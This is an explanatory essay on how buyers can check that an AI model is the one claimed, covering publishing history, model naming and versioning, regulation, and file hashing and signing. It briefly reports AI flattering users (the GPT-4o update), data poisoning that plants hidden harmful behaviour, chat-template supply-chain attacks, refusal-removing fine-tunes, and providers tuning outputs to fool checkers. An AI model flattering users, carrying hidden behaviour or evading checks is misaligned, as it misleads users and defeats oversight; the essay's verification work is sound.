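# Vouching that an AI model is what it claims to be: the checks and the institutions

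## What needs vouching for, and what publishers did

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A company or research group trains the model by running the software over huge amounts of text or images and gradually adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. Someone who later uses the model did not see the training, and receives a name for the model, the name of a maker (whoever trained it) and some statements about what the model can do, what went into it and how safe it is.

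Vouching for a model means giving the user good reason to believe those statements. A computer can do part of this, for instance by comparing two files. The rest depends on someone's word, so it matters who gives it and what they lose if they are wrong.

### Two routes from maker to user

A maker can publish a model's weights for anyone to download and run, which makes it an open-weight model. The files usually sit on a hub, a website that stores and distributes models for many makers; Hugging Face is the best known. Or the maker can keep the weights on its own machines and sell access to the model. The customer's software then sends each request over the internet to an address, called the endpoint, and receives the model's output. Such a service is usually called an API (application programming interface).

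The two routes are often combined. Once the weights are public, any company with enough hardware can load them and sell access through its own API. A company that runs a model for others is called a host, and a popular open-weight model may have a dozen hosts charging different prices. Someone who uses the model through a host depends on the maker, the hub and the host, which may have no contracts with one another.

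Models also change on their way to users. The most common change is quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, so it fits on fewer or cheaper processors, but rounding the weights shifts its answers slightly. Fine-tuning changes a model further by training it again on a smaller collection of examples. The new version may be better at legal drafting, or it may no longer be inclined to refuse dangerous requests. Both practices are ordinary and useful, and hubs carry many of the resulting variants, but offering a variant under the original's name is a problem. Serving a model other than the one named is called substitution, whether the host did it to save money or through a configuration error.

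How much a user can inspect depends on how they access the model. Someone who downloads it has the whole file, although reading through, say, 70 billion parameters won't reveal who trained the model or on what data. Someone who uses it through an API sees only its replies. These usually include a model name, but the host's software fills that in, and even an accurate name may not refer to the same system for long.

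### Why the user cannot judge alone

Economists have studied this position for more than fifty years, mostly using cars and doctors as examples. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose several hosts offer the same open-weight model. Some run it in full, and others run a heavily quantized copy that costs them less. Customers cannot tell them apart, so every host can charge only what an average copy is worth. That price does not cover the cost of running the full model, so the honest hosts lose money and either leave or start quantizing too. Average quality then falls, and customers will pay even less.

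Akerlof's own figures show that this can stop trade entirely. Used cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price *p*, only owners whose cars are worth less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Such a car is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer. It is worth less than the price whatever the price is, so nobody buys. The honest trade that never takes place would have gained an average of half a unit of value per car. Akerlof counts this loss as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

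The market for AI models has not vanished. Customers notice gross failures, and the largest makers have reputations to protect. Akerlof's result is better read here as describing a pressure on the market than as a forecast of collapse. That pressure is probably worst where many little-known hosts sell the same model.

Akerlof's car owner finds out after some months of driving whether the car is a lemon. With other goods, the buyer never learns the quality, even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. The term extended an older classification, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer illustrate in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. People know what they are getting with petrol, they inspect clothes before paying, and they learn about a wine by drinking it. Repairs are the standard example of a credence good. *Credence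 Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that new brake shoes work equally well whether or not the old ones needed replacing. It also gives the reverse case, in which a wisdom tooth may start to hurt although it was perfectly sound at the last check-up, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected anything.

Both cases carry over to models. Suppose a customer pays for an expensive model, asks for a summary of a contract and gets a decent one. A cheaper model would probably have managed that too, so the good summary is hardly evidence that the right model produced it. A poor summary proves little either, because the right model also makes mistakes and may answer differently the next time. The customer is left worrying that they paid for a service nobody provided. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes the same worry lasting after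 a repair is done and the bill is paid.

A model is a credence good only in some respects. Customers know its price before they buy, and a firm that uses it every day on its own documents will learn whether it is useful. But everyday use doesn't reveal which weights produced an answer, who trained them, on what data, or how the model would behave in situations the firm has not yet met. A statistical comparison of thousands of answers can settle some of these questions, but few customers will ever collect that many.

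Akerlof lists several institutions that counteract uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying it. But both work only if the customer eventually notices the fault. With a credence good, that is the step most likely to fail, so someone else has to notice the fault. Akerlof also describes a person who could do this, the merchant, who can tell good wares from bad and make a living from that skill by guaranteeing the good ones.

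### What publishers did for readers

Publishers were roughly this sort of merchant. Someone who bought a treatise on fevers could not repeat the physician's observations, just as an API customer cannot inspect the model's weights. The publisher paid for paper and typesetting before selling any copies, so it had a reason to reject manuscripts that would not sell or would cause trouble. The title page commonly gave a name and a place of sale, so readers knew where to complain. A publisher that sold bad books also gave readers reason to distrust the rest of its list.

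Historians disagree about how much of this came from the printing press itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print made texts fixed, because a press produced hundreds of copies of the same page, while scribes' copies had each differed. Part of her evidence was the errata list, a printed list of a book's mistakes, which is useful only if every copy has the same mistakes in the same places. (Similarly, a warning about a flaw in one version of a model helps only users who can tell which version they have.) In an early article on the impact of printing, Eisenstein called her speculations "possibly unfounded and certainly still shaky", but the thesis became the starting point for the whole field.

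The main attack on it came from Johns (1998), in *The Nature of the Book*, a study of printing in early modern England. Times Higher Education's *Printing practice done by the book* (2000), a review of the work, sums up the charge as one of confusing cause and effect. Johns argues that reliability was not inherent in the press, and that authors and printers had to establish it over time, often without success. In London, much of this work fell to the Stationers' Company, the guild of printers and booksellers. According to Whiki's *Johns 2009*, a set of reading notes on a later book by Johns, the Company could enter printing houses to check the quality of the work, and its rules required printers to work at home, under the moral authority of a household. In a passage reproduced in *the royal society and the profession of knowledge*, Johns describes writers also banding together, sometimes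 as a corporate body that licensed books and so marked them as credible.

The printing press alone did not provide any of this. The London printing house that later produced Newton's *Principia* owed its start to John Streater, a republican soldier and pamphleteer. According to the review in Times Higher Education, he was court-martialled and repeatedly imprisoned.

Johns's case of Galileo's Moon shows what could go wrong. Galileo published *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger") in Venice in 1610. It reported mountains on the Moon and four moons around Jupiter, and included copperplate pictures of the Moon's surface. The same year, a printer in Frankfurt published an edition with woodcuts instead. *The nature of a revolution*, an exhibition text by Jani that draws on Johns, traces what happened to the pictures. The Frankfurt edition reversed the order of the first two pictures of the Moon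 and rotated them. Later printers across Europe mostly worked from that version, and the pictures lost more surface detail in each of the London editions of 1653 and 1683. An authorised reprint from Bologna in 1655 was an exception, with accurate pictures. A Londoner with a handsome copy from 1683 could not have told from the page that the pictures were wrong.

Jani, like many writers, calls the Frankfurt edition pirated. *Three Bright Galilean Stars*, from the Linda Hall Library, a research library in Kansas City that owns copies of both 1610 editions, rejects the word because the Venetian licence had no force in Frankfurt and Galileo knew of the edition. His manuscript asks for the star charts in white on black, as the Frankfurt edition printed them and the Venice edition did not. So the edition Galileo never authorised had worse pictures of the Moon but, quite possibly, star charts closer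 to what he wanted. A user likewise can't assume that an unofficial copy of an open-weight model is either good or bad. A stranger's quantized version may be excellent, and the lack of the maker's approval means only that the maker has not vouched for it.

According to Stallybrass, most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein. Stallybrass himself sides with her and argues that printing's revolutionary effects were even greater than she had proposed. The Galileo case is compatible with both Johns's view and Eisenstein's. The Frankfurt press gave its buyers the same pictures, much as Eisenstein would predict, but the pictures were wrong. Printing could keep a text the same throughout an edition, but readers depended on the people in the trade to start from the right original.

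Eisenstein's view fits model files better than it ever fit seventeenth-century books, because a digital copy can match its original bit for bit and a computer can confirm the match. Johns's view is the better fit for an API, because the customer has no copy of the model, and whether it stays the same from one day to the next depends entirely on the host's conduct.

### Where the comparison stops

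Publishers rarely checked every fact, and readers who assumed they did were wrong. Even a perfect copy of the Venice edition would have misled its owner a little. According to Jani, Galileo made one crater larger in the published pictures than in his own ink drawings to strengthen his argument that the Moon resembles the Earth. The printed text also had errors. Linda Hall Library describes copies in which Galileo changed "diameters" to "half-diameters" by hand, but he could correct only the copies he handled.

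Another observer, Johannes Kepler, persuaded astronomers. Kepler, mathematician to the Holy Roman Emperor, watched Jupiter with several guests from 30 August to 9 September 1610. Each drew in chalk what he saw through the telescope, without knowing what the others had drawn, and they compared the drawings only afterwards. The account Kepler published in 1611 was, according to the library, the first independent verification of Galileo's observations. Different people had to vouch that a copy was faithful and that its claims were true. Similarly, proof that an AI model file is the maker's own does not establish whether the maker described it truthfully.

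Public trust in the press is low today. In September 2026, 33 per cent of Americans trusted the mass media, according to a Gallup poll reported in Saad's *U.S. Media Trust* (2026) and Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). Fischer notes that this was up from a record low of 28 per cent the year before. In 1972 it was 68 per cent, according to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025). Tobitt's *Publishing trends for 2026* (2026) summarises a Reuters Institute survey of nearly 100,000 people in 48 markets, in which 37 per cent said they trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the series began in 2015. Only about a fifth said they trust the answers of AI chatbots.

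These figures measure trust, which can differ from reliability. Fischer reports that the recovery in the American figure came from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8 to 22 per cent in a single year while that of Democrats slipped from 51 to 50. Newspapers' fact-checking is very unlikely to have improved that much in a year, and only for Republican readers. The legal scholar Jack Balkin says public debate needs intermediaries that are both "trusted and trustworthy". In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri applies this test to AI companies and thinks they fall short, because their business models tend to reward engagement over the public's welfare and because global firms are strangers to the communities they serve. Abiri is writing about public discourse, not the identity of models, but the same test suits a body that vouches for models, which has to be good at vouching and has to convince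 people that it is.

Akerlof also warns that institutions that resolve uncertainty about quality tend to be large, and that concentrated power brings its own harms. For example, a guild that can inspect every printing house for bad workmanship can also decide who gets to print.

The press as it stands is therefore a doubtful candidate for the job, and the older book trade was never as dependable as its reputation. The separate tasks are still worth having, whoever performs them for AI models. There are five:

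1. Fix the text. Everyone who buys a given edition gets the same words. With a model, this means the same weights run in the same way for everyone who asks for it by a given name, until someone announces a change.
2. Put a name on it. A party that readers can find, and complain to, answers for the work.
3. Select. The publisher turns some work away, so that appearing on the list means something. A catalogue that accepts every upload does not do this.
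4. Stand to lose. If the work is bad, the publisher pays for it in money, reputation or future custom. For a credence good, that requires somebody able to detect the fault.
5. Issue corrections. When an error comes to light, the publisher says so in public and identifies the copies that contain it.

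## Writing the claim down so that it can be checked

The binder of a printed book sewed the title page to the text it described. A model's name has no such attachment to its weights, and a seller who says "this is model X" is making several statements at once. Any of them can be false while the others are true. The files may be genuine although the maker's test results are wrong, or the results may be right for a version that the host no longer runs. A buyer who wants to check anything should first write the statements down separately. Five lines are enough for a claim sheet:

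- **Files:** which weight files, in exactly which version.
- **Issuer:** who published the files and answers for them.
- **Origin:** which earlier model and which data the issuer started from.
- **Served:** what actually runs when the user sends a request.
- **Properties:** what the model can do, how often it errs and what it refuses.

### A hospital fills in the sheet

Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters from doctors' notes. It has chosen Alder-70B, an open-weight model from Alder Labs (both names are invented). The hospital can download the weights and run them on its own servers, or pay a hosting company to run the model.

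| Line | Download | Rent from a host |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The maker's release of 3 March, with a hash for each file | "Alder-70B", according to the host |
| Issuer | Alder Labs, through its account on a hub | Alder Labs for the weights, the host for the service |
| Origin | Alder Labs's own base model, fine-tuned on medical text, according to its model card | The same, if the host runs the files it names |
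| Served | Those files at 16 bits, with the hospital's own instructions and software | An endpoint named "alder-70b"; bits, filters and software not stated |
| Properties | 11 serious errors in 500 test letters, on this set-up | 13 serious errors in 500 test letters, on whatever answered on 4 May |

A hospital that runs the model itself pays more, because it needs processors with enough memory for all the weights and staff to maintain them. But it can fill in the files and served lines from its own records. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) similarly notes that researchers can run a known version of an open-weight model if they have enough computing power. It adds that even a model with open weights can change or become unavailable. The hospital should therefore keep its own copy and record the files' hashes, which are short values that change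 whenever a file does.

Downloading doesn't help with the origin line. The hospital has only Alder Labs's word for the training data, whichever column it chooses.

If a customer rents access to a model, the weakest part of the claim is the line stating which model was served. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on verifying which model a coding service uses, warns that the name used by a gateway (a service that passes requests on to models) is a different identifier from that of the upstream release. Citing the public model card identifies a release but does not establish what the gateway ran. According to *ContextEcho* (2026), the host Together AI had an endpoint called "DeepSeek-V3" that served the later V3-0324 weights. Both versions came from DeepSeek, and the newer one may well have been better, but a customer who had tested the older version was relying on results for different weights.

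### What a name has to do

Software engineers mostly solved this problem long ago. A public warning about a security flaw lists the affected versions of a program, and anyone can look up which version they have. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that claims about hosted AI systems lack a comparable way to identify the version they describe, and it defines what is missing.

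Ristea and Mavroudis start with an identifier *i*, such as a model name. A resolution *r* maps the identifier to a particular configuration of the system, written *r(i)*, or to nothing, written ⊥. The context *C* is the range of circumstances in which someone wants to rely on the identifier: a period of time, a country, a group of users or some combination. The resolution is stable for that identifier if *r(i; c)* is the same configuration for every observation *c* within *C*, a property they call referential stability.

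Whether an identifier is stable therefore depends on the context. The name "alder-70b" might refer to the same model for an afternoon but not for a year, or for customers in Germany but not across Europe. Git, the system most programmers use to store their code, has identifiers that differ in stability. A branch name is designed to move to newer work, a tag by convention stays on the same commit, and a commit hash always refers to the same contents because Git computes it from them.

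A claim is bound if its identifier resolves to something and is stable over the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound. The identifier must resolve to something because a name that always leads nowhere would also count as stable. "Alder-70B makes 13 serious errors in 500 letters" asserts both that some configuration produced this result and that later users of the name will reach that configuration. If the second assertion is false, the first may still be true, but nobody can use the name to find the system it describes.

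This matters most when someone tries to repeat a test. A researcher who gets a different result cannot tell whether the original claim was wrong, the two methods differed, or the host changed something between the tests. An auditor who examined a model before its release has the same difficulty when testing it again afterwards.

A good deal can change while the name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis count all of the following as part of the configuration:

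- The weights themselves.
- The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the provider puts before the user's text.
- Retrieval and tools, which let the model look things up or run other programs.
- Filters and misuse classifiers, which block some requests or answers.
- Inference settings, such as how much randomness goes into choosing each word.
- Serving software and hardware.
- Routing, which decides where a request goes. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, as Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, records.

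Most such changes are ordinary maintenance, and some improve safety. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that hides a change by tuning the new configuration to give the old answers to questions a checker is likely to ask. Their argument does not depend on the provider being dishonest, however.

### Counting OpenAI's fingerprints

As a partial remedy, makers often let customers choose between an alias, such as gpt-4o, whose underlying model can change, and a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) lists using the bare alias as a bad programming habit and recommends that developers always specify and record an immutable version. This is sensible advice if the dated name always refers to the same model.

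Ristea and Mavroudis tested this with a field called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI's servers attach to answers. OpenAI says this field identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the requests in batches of 100, all with the same prompt, the same random seed and the randomness setting at zero. All came from one account at one stable US internet address, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

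| Name requested, steadiest first | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names were little better than the aliases. Even for the most consistent one, the most common value appeared on fewer than one answer in five. Occasional upgrades can't explain this variation. Each name had 116 batches, and gpt-4.1 returned 223 different values, so some batches must have contained more than one.

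The values followed a pattern. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the alias as pointing to the August version at the time. gpt-4.1 shared 156 values with its dated counterpart. The field evidently records something about the system, but a buyer cannot use it as a reference, because an auditor who saw one value in March and another in April would have learned almost nothing.

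Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that no endpoint they examined, dated or not, resolves stably enough. They are right if every difference in hardware or serving software makes a new configuration. But they also define failure as a name resolving to *materially* different configurations, and the fingerprint field cannot show which differences are material. OpenAI has never published precisely what the fingerprint covers, and has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer interface. A large service may spread requests over many groups of machines that run identical weights with slightly different software. Ristea and Mavroudis counted fingerprints but did not compare the accompanying answers, so their study gives no evidence that the model's behaviour changed, and a constant fingerprint would not have proved that it stayed the same.

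Facchini did compare answers for one of the same dated names, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. It received the same 5,400 requests in September 2025 and September 2026, each asking it to decide whether and how much to invest in a start-up. Only the founder's name and university varied between requests. The overall pattern of bias differed between the two years (p = 0.005 on a joint test of nine effects). For instance, the advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The evidence is weaker than the joint test suggests, because no single effect survived the strictest correction for multiple testing. Facchini also cannot say whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it.

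A third run five weeks later found no detectable change, with the same advantage at 0.38. Requests to the same model name had returned 163 fingerprints in two months that spring. The periods don't overlap, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that most fingerprint changes make little difference to the answers. Results for other model names were less steady. Over the same five weeks, the elite advantage in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same name, although a single repeat is not enough to show how much the model varies from run to run.

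The hospital should still ask for a dated version, because that at least rules out an announced move to a new release. But it should treat the date as the host's promise and repeat its own test from time to time.

### Copies, updates and shared models

Whether two systems are "the same model" depends on which line of the sheet the buyer cares about.

The first case is a quantized copy. If the host stores Alder-70B at 8 bits, the files and their hashes no longer match the maker's, but the model's origin is unchanged. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on recognising related models, one method that compares weights directly could not handle quantized copies, because they store their numbers differently. A person reading the answers might not notice a difference. The copy is good enough for many uses, but the hospital worries about rare errors, such as a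 misread dose, which rounding could make more common without changing the average score much. It should test the 8-bit copy as if it were a new model, and the served line should give the number of bits.

A fine-tuned copy also keeps its origin, but someone may have deliberately changed its properties. *CertClaim* lists four variants of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One is fine-tuned to work as an agent, and another has had its tendency to refuse requests removed. All four have the same base model, but a claim about what that model refuses is worthless for the second of these variants. The paper gives only the base model and the role of each variant, and marks the exact checkpoint (the saved set of weights) as not supplied. On a claim sheet, the origin line would be filled in and the files line would be blank. This is common, and it means a reader can't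 be sure of obtaining the same variant.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a harder case because OpenAI changed its own model and kept the name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began releasing a new version in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In under a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again. During the release and the rollback, two people using "GPT-4o" at the same time could get different weights.

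OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year since launch. Every version was called GPT-4o, which was enough for someone asking who made the model. But a psychologist who measured on 23 April how the model responded to troubled users would have had no result for the version those users were talking to on 26 April, and could not have known from the name that the model had changed.

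The opposite problem is one model with two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. A finding about how well Fable summarises contracts very probably holds for Mythos too, but a finding that Fable declines to help with a cyberattack does not, because the safeguards differ. The separate names are useful because a buyer can see from them that the served line differs, even though the origin is shared.

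### Where the law draws the line

Legislators have had to decide when a changed model counts as a new one for documentation purposes. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually its maker. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat anything the maker does to a model after the start of its main training run, including after release, as part of the same model. All the versions of GPT-4o in that April week would therefore count as one model. The maker must keep the model's documentation up to date but does not have to start new documentation for each version.

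A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the new provider only has to document the modification.

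Suppose training Alder-70B took 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. The hospital fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens (word fragments) of its own letters. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take similarly little computation. The threshold is a convenient way to decide who must provide documents, but it is a poor guide to whether a model still behaves as its maker described. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

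An odd provision covers modifiers who neither know nor can estimate the original model's compute. They must use a third of a fixed value, which is 10²⁵ operations if the original model is classed as posing systemic risk and 10²³ otherwise. Alder-70B is not classed that way, so the threshold would drop sixtyfold, from 2 × 10²⁴ to about 3 × 10²², merely because Alder Labs had not disclosed its figure. The guidelines are not binding. They set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, which only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret authoritatively.

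The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report no later than the release of a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The total includes the developer's own later fine-tuning. The statute does not define "substantially modified version" and, unlike the Commission, sets no numerical threshold for it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must instead publish a description of how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a report, so in effect each large company sets its own standard. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must also publish the report, but need not explain how they decide.

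The California law requires a large developer to publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. When it substantially modifies a model, it must summarise its risk assessments but does not have to justify the modification. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore overstate the law when they describe it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to their systems.

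Neither threshold would cover a host that moved Alder-70B from 16 bits to 8, because quantization needs little or no training computation and the California law applies to those who train very large models. So if the hospital rents the model, its contract has to specify which changes count, such as new weights, fewer bits or different filters, and how much notice the host must give. A general promise on the host's website is a weak substitute. Facchini reviewed the documents of six firms and found notice periods from zero to six months, mostly in pages the firms could edit at will. In both cases that Facchini could check, the firm had missed its own deadline.

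## Checking downloaded files with hashes and signatures

The hospital has downloaded Alder-70B and wants to know whether the files on its disk are the ones Alder Labs released on 3 March. Free software can check this and show who approved the files, provided Alder Labs hashed and signed them before the release.

### Two files and one altered bit

The check relies on hashes. SHA-256, the usual hash function for models, turns a file of any length into a value of 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and nobody knows how to construct two different files that share one. The maker and the user each do part of the work:

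1. The maker computes the hash of every file in the release.
2. The maker lists the file names and hashes in a single document, the manifest.
3. The maker signs the manifest and publishes it with the files.
4. The user downloads everything and checks the signature on the manifest.
5. The user computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

A toy model has two files. The first, settings.txt, contains the letters "abc". The second, weights.bin, contains only the character "0", which a computer stores as the bits 00110000. The last bit flips on the way from the maker to the user, which turns the "0" into a "1".

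| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| settings.txt | ba7816bf…f20015ad | ba7816bf…f20015ad |
| weights.bin | 5feceb66…27fb57e9 | 6b86b273…b7875b4b |

These are real SHA-256 values, shortened to their first and last eight characters. The two values for weights.bin look unrelated, although the files differ by only one bit. Changing one of the roughly 1.1 trillion bits in Alder-70B would produce an equally obvious mismatch. But comparing the values doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

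The manifest should cover the release's settings and chat template as well as its weights. The chat template is a small text file that arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects. Changing it can change the model's behaviour without changing any weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses such files. The attack works if the maker signs only the weights, but fails if the signature covers the whole release and the user checks it when running the model. According to the paper, makers on open hubs rarely sign the whole release.

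### Hashing a terabyte

A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up a terabyte. To hash it, a computer has to read every byte, which takes a little over two hours on a basic cloud disk that reads 125 mebibytes (about 131 million bytes) per second.

Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed the check on a disk of that speed with 140 gigabytes of files, the size of Alder-70B. The download took 37 minutes. Hashing the files afterwards added 20 minutes, because the computer had to read them from disk again. Hashing them as they arrived added less than 0.1 per cent to the download time. At the speed Kliukovkin measured, a second pass over a terabyte would take about two hours and twenty minutes, so it is faster to hash during the download.

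With a faster disk, the processor becomes the bottleneck. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an older model with 1.6 billion weights took up to 26 seconds to hash, depending on the hash function. If each weight takes 32 bits, the slowest rate was about 250 megabytes per second, at which a terabyte would take more than an hour. Spreading the files over several processor cores shortens this, and *Sentry* reports speeding up the check as much as 269 times by moving it to the graphics processor that runs the model.

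The hospital will check its files when they arrive and perhaps again at each restart, so the time this takes is not a problem. It matters more for large operators. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, estimate that a typical large operator may have to verify dozens of variants a day, which takes hours of processor time.

### Who published the hash?

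Hubs list hashes for the files they carry, and a user can compare a download's hash with the listed one. This catches damaged downloads, but it offers little protection if someone breaks into the hub, because an intruder who can replace a file there can probably replace its listed hash too. A hash on the maker's own website is better, but then the user has to trust that site.

A digital signature ties the manifest to its signer. The maker holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the manifest, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the manifest. The user still has to find out whose public key it is. The maker has to guard the private key for years, since a thief could use it to sign anything.

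Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads with personal keys, but few did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed uploads in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Outsiders also could not easily check the signatures. According to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), Hugging Face did not expose its users' public keys, so the study had to rely on the "verified" label on the hub's own pages.

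The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has since produced a common format called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the format stores the manifest and a single signature covering it in a separate file, so the maker does not have to alter the model's own files. If the maker signed each file individually, someone could combine genuine weights from one release with genuine settings from another. Such a mixture fails verification when one signature covers the whole manifest. An incomplete copy also fails, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates by deleting one settings file from a signed model.

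The format accepts ordinary keys and company certificates, but Google (2025), which helped develop it, recommends Sigstore, a free signing service that spares makers from guarding a key. An employee of Alder Labs would use it like this:

1. She logs in to an account, for instance at GitHub or through her company's own login service.
2. Her computer creates a pair of keys for this one signature.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the email address of her account. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, a page named after the part of the service that issues it.
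4. Her computer signs the manifest and destroys the private key.
5. Sigstore enters the signature, the public key and the hash in a public log, with the time.

The certificate has long expired by the time the hospital checks the signature. The hospital can still accept the signature because the log entry shows that the employee signed while the certificate was valid.

The log also helps to expose forgeries. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, compare it to the public logs of website certificates that followed the 2011 hacking of DigiNotar, a certificate company. A website's owner can find a bad certificate in those logs and raise the alarm, though the logs do not stop anyone from issuing one. Similarly, a thief who takes over the employee's account can sign as her, because Sigstore, as its *Security model* acknowledges, treats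 control of an account as proof of identity. Alder Labs would see the unexpected entry if somebody there was watching the log.

As Kliukovkin points out, anything the account has ever signed still passes the check, so an attacker who controls the storage can hand out an old release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same maker. Google therefore goes too far when it argues that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model. The hospital can guard against such a substitution by also comparing the hashes with the ones on its claim sheet.

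### Who signs

IBM tells users of its Granite models to download all the weight files, make sure that nobody has added, removed or changed anything in the folder, and then check the signature with a single command. The command specifies the account that should have signed, Granite.Preview at IBM, and the login service that should have confirmed the account, which IBM runs itself. The service matters because one with lax checks might let a stranger register somebody else's email address.

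The command skips two items that the download software uses for bookkeeping, and everything else in the folder must match the manifest. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break it. The instructions give one version number for the checking tool in the text and a different one in the install command.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* shows a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 with a "Signed" badge. Users check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so a valid result shows that NVIDIA published the files, not that Meta did. Users following the instructions download the certificate from the same service as the model, so anyone worried about a break-in at NVIDIA should compare it with a copy saved earlier.

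Google has prototyped automatic signing on Kaggle, a hub it owns. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes how the hub signs each model during the upload, under the uploader's hub account. Uploaders no longer have to sign models themselves, a chore that probably put off most people on Hugging Face. But because the hub both confirms the uploader's identity and makes the signature, someone who took over the hub could sign in any user's name, though the forgeries would appear in the public log.

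Few model makers are known to sign their releases. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, all large makers of open-weight models, do not appear in these accounts of adoption as signers of their own releases, and Google's announcements do not mention signatures on its own open-weight models. A maker may sign without announcing it, so the hospital should look for a signature file in the release (IBM's is called model.sig) and, if there is none, ask Alder Labs.

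### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular account or key approved exactly these files. This verifies the files line of the claim sheet and most of the issuer line.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. If someone slipped poisoned examples into the training data and gave the model a hidden harmful behaviour, the developer would sign that model like any other, and the signature check would succeed. Google's case for signing assumes that nobody has compromised the machines used for training. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, so that an insider cannot alter the weights in between without leaving a trace.

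CoSAI would also like makers to sign statements about their training data and test results. That would stop Alder Labs from quietly rewriting its claims later, but it wouldn't show that the claims were true. CoSAI also suggests that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. Signing seems more likely to expose them to such claims, since a signature makes it hard for a maker to deny having released the faulty model.

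### The break at conversion

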